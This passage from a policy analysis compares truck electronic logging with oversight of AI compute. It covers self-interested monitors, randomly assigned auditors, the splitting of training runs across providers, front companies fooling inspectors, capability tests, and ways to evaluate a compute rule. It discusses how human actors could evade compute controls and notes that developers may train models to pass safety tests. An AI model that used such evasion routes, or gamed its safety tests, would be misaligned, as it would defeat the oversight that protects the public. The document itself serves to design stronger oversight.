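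Scarcity may be a weaker barrier in five years than it is now. Johor's contracted capacity grew almost sixfold in less than three years. The 2,300 megawatts now contracted would be enough for some 1.6 million AI chips, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Some of that capacity is not yet built or is not for AI, but the growth shows how quickly a location can become important when companies want to build there. A country that could obtain chips without US permission, perhaps from Chinese manufacturers, could attract customers whom others turn away.

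To detect such movements, Heim and Egan proposed that US providers tell the government every six months how much compute they had supplied to each region, including to customers below the reporting threshold. Regulators could then see whether use by Chinese companies fell after 17 February 2027, when existing data centres must have a licence, and whether it rose elsewhere. Comparing Chinese companies with other foreign customers over the same months would separate the rule's effect from general growth in demand. However, the figures would cover only US providers, so regulators could not use them to tell whether a customer had moved to a foreign provider or given up on renting compute.

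## Where does the trucking comparison hold, and what safeguards follow?

The trucking evidence is most useful for predicting how people respond to monitoring. It is less useful for judging how much those responses matter, because a road-safety rule can succeed even if some drivers still cheat, but a compute rule could fail because of a single customer.

The table compares the two systems as of December 2026. The trucking counts come from FMCSA, including its *Registration Statistics*, and the crash figures are provisional. Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* gives the number of US checks on exported goods.

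| Feature | Truck logs | Compute oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Parties monitored | 2.1 million registered carriers, many of which don't need ELDs | Probably a few dozen developers above the EU threshold, plus customers of data centres abroad |
| Who runs the monitor | The carrier, using a device that its supplier certifies | The developer itself, or a data centre that checks its own customers |
| Who pays for it | The carrier | The developer or the data centre |
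| Frequency of inspection | About 3.2 million roadside inspections, apparently in a year | About 1,500 US checks a year on controlled exports of every kind |
| Reward for breaking the rule | Perhaps $330 a day per truck | Anything from less paperwork to an entire training run |
| Link between proxy and harm | Long hours cause fatigue, which causes some crashes | More compute usually means more capability, which someone may misuse |
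| Visibility of harm | 163,436 crashes and 4,496 deaths, including those involving buses | No agreed count, and the worst harms may not have happened yet |

### Similar incentives

The strongest similarity is that the monitor depends on the party it monitors, so an ELD supplier or a data centre can keep a customer by ignoring violations. The incentive is even stronger when an AI company owns its data centres, as Google does, or has close financial ties with a compute provider, as OpenAI has with Microsoft. Heim and colleagues warn that provider and developer would then both gain from false reports. They suggest more outside scrutiny of such pairs and a whistleblower scheme.

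The reward for cheating also varies widely within each field. Owner-operators who lease their trucks to a larger carrier earn more than employees because they must cover the cost of the truck, and the National Academies note that this can increase their incentive to break safety rules. In AI, blacklisted customers have much more to gain from cheating than well-known developers do, and a high overall compliance rate would mostly reflect the developers' behaviour.

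Both proxies also leave out serious risks. According to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*, research has found that fatal truck crashes have a fairly limited link to fatigue and a much stronger one to unsafe driving, which the logs don't record. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that some of the most worrying uses of AI, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional amounts of compute.

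### Rare harms and determined evaders

If crashes happened independently, chance would typically move a count of 163,436 by about 400, or 0.25 percent. A 1 percent change would stand out, but its cause would be hard to work out. An AI regulator might see no change at all. Suppose that without any rule, the chance of a catastrophe involving an illegally trained model were 2 percent each year. Even if the rule did nothing, five years would pass without one about 90 percent of the time (0.98⁵).

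Averages are also less informative when one success can do most of the damage. If ELDs prevented 95 percent of illegal driving hours, they would remove most of the extra risk from those hours. But suppose ten groups try to train a dangerous model in secret, and inspectors have a 95 percent chance of stopping each one. The chance that at least one group succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 percent

It would be lower if the groups all relied on the same provider or method, but then several might succeed together.

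The same problem affects inspection targets. Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, provided that larger sites get more visits. But a smuggler doesn't choose a site at random. If visits come at random times, a site that inspectors visit every two months on average has about a 5 percent chance of going six months without a visit, while a small site that they visit every two years on average has a 78 percent chance. A small site can't host a leading training run by itself, but it could host part of one, or a less demanding project that is still dangerous.

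Having few large developers helps the regulator in one respect. FMCSA could never examine two million carriers in depth, but an AI regulator could get to know 30 companies well. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) cites, as a precedent for AI, the 18 arms-control inspections a year that the United States and Russia agreed to make of each other's nuclear facilities. The paper also estimates that secretly developing a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, would cost roughly $441 million under one proposed international agreement. Spending on that scale leaves invoices, loans and payrolls for investigators to find.

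Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining several checks because a determined evader could get past any one of them. If two independent checks each miss 20 percent of evaders, together they miss 4 percent. But if both rely on the same company documents, a convincing front company might fool both, and together they would still miss 20 percent. The checks therefore need different sources of evidence, such as ownership records and visits to the chips.

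### Auditors that companies don't choose

Outside certification, which truck inspectors and carriers' groups want for ELDs, would make monitors less likely to help customers cheat. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters who hires the outsider. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied 473 plants and changed this system for 233 of them, while the rest kept it. They assigned auditors to the 233 plants at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had an independent agency recheck some of the results. In the second year, they added a bonus for accuracy.

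Auditors chosen by the plants systematically underreported pollution. Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 80 percent less common, according to 3ie, and the plants also polluted less. Duflo and colleagues introduced most of the changes together, so the trial doesn't show how much each contributed.

Grunewald's proposal for AI chips keeps part of the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Importers would have to hire an auditor, but they could choose among firms that the Bureau of Industry and Security had accredited. The bureau would approve each firm's audit plan and could penalise a firm that didn't follow it. That is better than self-certification, but auditors would still compete for the importers' business. It would be safer for the bureau to assign auditors at random and pay them from a levy on chip sales.

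Avellar and Grunewald also want accredited auditors to confirm that exporters investigate their customers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose independent audits of AI developers, with access to confidential information, and a body to oversee the auditors. They warn that auditors who compete for a company's contracts may end up "rubber stamping" its claims. Insurers, regulators or an industry levy could pay the auditors instead, but Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these because there is little evidence on which works best.

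Grunewald estimates that inspecting chips would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 percent of their purchase price. That is about $3,000 per inspection, which Grunewald calls an upper bound, though it seems low for a visit to a data centre abroad. Even if inspections cost ten times as much, they would add little to the cost of the chips. The bureau has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, so it needs the help.

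Audits are likely to create false confidence. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a site with non-working copies of servers, with serial-number stickers attached, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to verify everyone's credentials and check that the machines work. Audits also give more people access to trade secrets, so a careless or dishonest auditor could be a security risk.

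### Totals across providers

To catch customers who split their workloads, Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing how much compute each provider supplies to each customer. Providers would work out the totals from bills and usage records, report them twice a year, and share information with one another. The regulator could then use a method like Seferis and Fist's to look for parts of the same training run.

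Two reports a year would be too slow to stop most runs. A customer that started a 90-day run just after one report would finish it about three months before the next. The records would still help investigators afterwards, but interrupting the run would require providers to send warnings during it. The totals would also leave out chips a company owns, a limit that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes for all cloud billing records.

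Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive, but give no figure for their cost. Providers already collect most of the data for billing, so the main expenses would probably be a secure shared system and staff to follow up its alerts.

The shared system could damage privacy and competition. Rival providers might learn who their competitors' largest customers are, and a hacker who broke into one database could see which companies were training large models. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also cites criticism that identity checks in the cloud conflict with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could limit the intrusion by reporting a customer only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. But this would miss most structuring, since no single provider would see anything wrong.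 A better compromise would be for providers to share customer identifiers and for the regulator to see a name only when that customer's total across providers crosses the threshold.

### Tests of what models can do

Capability tests are the best safeguard against developers who improve their models in ways that compute records miss. Brundage and colleagues would focus audits on models that are no more than a year behind the best available models on a broad set of tests, regardless of how much compute went into them. Auditors would also examine the company's security and its internal use of AI, since a model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has access to it.

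Testing is expensive, and few people know how to do it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of leading models. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. If a thorough evaluation took ten people two months, 100 staff could do about 60 a year. That might cover every major new model but not every update, because if 20 developers each updated one model a month, there would be 240 versions a year to test. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend automated monitoring between the larger reviews and a new review after any major change.

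Developers may respond to safety tests by training models to pass them, just as the teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example were tempted to teach to the test. A model that does well on familiar tests may still be dangerous in other ways, so keeping some tests secret would help. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that small start-ups may also give up on a product because they can't manage even a basic audit.

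Tests also can't cover a model that its developer never discloses. Providers might notice such a model running at large scale, but *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* leaves open whether misuse would take enough compute to stand out. Capability tests therefore work best on companies that want to sell their models openly, and inspectors and investigators still have to deal with customers who intend to keep a model secret.

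### Common rules across countries

If several countries had the same rules, as Heim and colleagues recommend, customers would gain less by moving. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a legal duty for cloud providers to log customers' use, report suspicious activity, and refuse large amounts of compute to anyone they haven't verified.

Experience with shell companies suggests that common rules alone are not enough. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, requires firms that set up companies to identify the real owners. In 2010 and 2011, researchers posed as customers and sent more than 7,000 emails to such firms around the world. Zimmerman reports in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies* that 48 percent of the replies did not demand proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none at all. Compliance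 was highest where governments regulated and audited the firms. An untraceable company was three times as hard to get in a tax haven as in a wealthy developed country.

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compared these results with a second round of emails in 2020 and 2021. Countries had tightened their laws between the two rounds, but compliance had not clearly improved and may have fallen. The comparison is preliminary, and a company that costs a few thousand dollars to set up is very different from 10,000 rented chips. A provider with $65 million at stake can afford to investigate a customer thoroughly, though it also has more to lose by turning the customer away. Governments that agree on common compute rules should therefore also agree to audit providers.

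The main drawback would be years of negotiation, and countries might settle for a weak standard so that more of them would join. Privacy law could also be an obstacle, since European courts have twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report a customer to the government of the allied country where the customer is based, and that government would then share some information with the United States. Foreign customers might find this easier to accept, but their government might protect a national AI company by passing on as little as possible.

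### Help for small providers

A high threshold would spare most small providers the checks, and a shared online platform could also help. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security set one up to review documents automatically, which should reduce the advantage large companies get from their own compliance departments.

An industry levy, one of the options that Brundage and colleagues list for funding AI audits, could fund direct financial support for small providers. If 200 small providers each needed $100,000 a year, the levy would have to raise $20 million a year. Large providers would pay most of it and would probably object to subsidising their competitors.

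Support could also keep careless providers in business, and a complete exemption would attract customers who want to avoid checks. A provider might split itself into several companies to stay small enough to qualify. Paying for small providers' checks would be better than exempting them. Providers that received the money should face occasional audits.

### What the ELD rollout made measurable

Researchers could look for displacement in trucking because officers were already recording both hours violations and unsafe driving. They could also make comparisons using the two enforcement dates and the large carriers that already used ELDs.

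The data didn't include each carrier's mileage, identify exempt trucks, or reliably link carriers that had re-registered. Most carriers also faced the same deadlines during the freight boom, so researchers couldn't cleanly separate the mandate's effects from the market's.

### Building the evaluation into a compute rule

A regulator should start collecting baseline data before it announces the rule, because customers may act early, as Chinese companies did when they rushed to reserve chips in November 2026. The baseline should include behaviour that the rule won't monitor, such as workloads below the threshold, purchases of other companies' model answers, spending on foreign providers, and orders for chips. This baseline is easier to build for compute than for trucking, because compute providers keep detailed bills. A regulator could order them to preserve the previous year's records, then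 use those records to reconstruct much of the baseline.

Providers could then start on different dates, with a random draw deciding who goes first. Those still waiting would be the comparison group. Customers might move between the groups, though, as in this invented example:

| Providers | Large workloads before | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start in January | 100 | 80 | −20 |
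| Start in July | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| All | 200 | 200 | 0 |

A simple difference-in-differences calculation would estimate that the rule prevented 40 workloads (−20 − 20), when 20 customers had moved to providers that weren't yet checking. The regulator should therefore watch the overall total as well as the gap between groups. It could also assign start dates to customers instead of providers, so that moving to another provider wouldn't postpone a customer's check.

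Staggering the dates is less safe because some customers go unchecked for longer. The regulator could reduce this danger by checking the largest and riskiest customers immediately and staggering only the rest. There may also be too few providers for a reliable comparison. With six in each group, one big contract could change the result. In that case, every provider could start on the same day, and the regulator could randomly vary how often it audits them. That would test the effect of auditing, but not of the rule as a whole.

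Because catastrophes are too rare to count, the evaluation also needs a direct test of evasion. Investigators could pose as front companies and try to rent large amounts of compute, much as the researchers did with shell companies. Even if providers correctly refused all 100 test customers, the true failure rate could be about 3 percent. At that rate, an evader who approached 30 providers would have a 60 percent chance of finding at least one that accepted (1 − 0.97³⁰).

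Before the rule starts, the regulator should publish the results that would count as failure. For example, it might say that the rule has failed if more than 5 percent of test customers get through, or if displacement cancels more than half of the gain after 18 months. It could measure displacement as

share offset = rise in unrecorded compute ÷ fall in recorded compute

If restricted customers' recorded use fell by 10²⁵ operations and their use of providers outside the rule rose by 6 × 10²⁴, the share would be 60 percent and the rule would fail. The regulator would have to estimate the unrecorded use from chip sales or investigations, and the estimates could be badly wrong. The formula also can't include answers bought from another company's model, so capability tests would have to cover those.

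A failure criterion is useful only if the regulator is willing to act on it. Gujarat's pollution regulator approved the changes under study and joined the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. In January 2015 the regulator changed its rules so that plants could no longer choose their own auditors.
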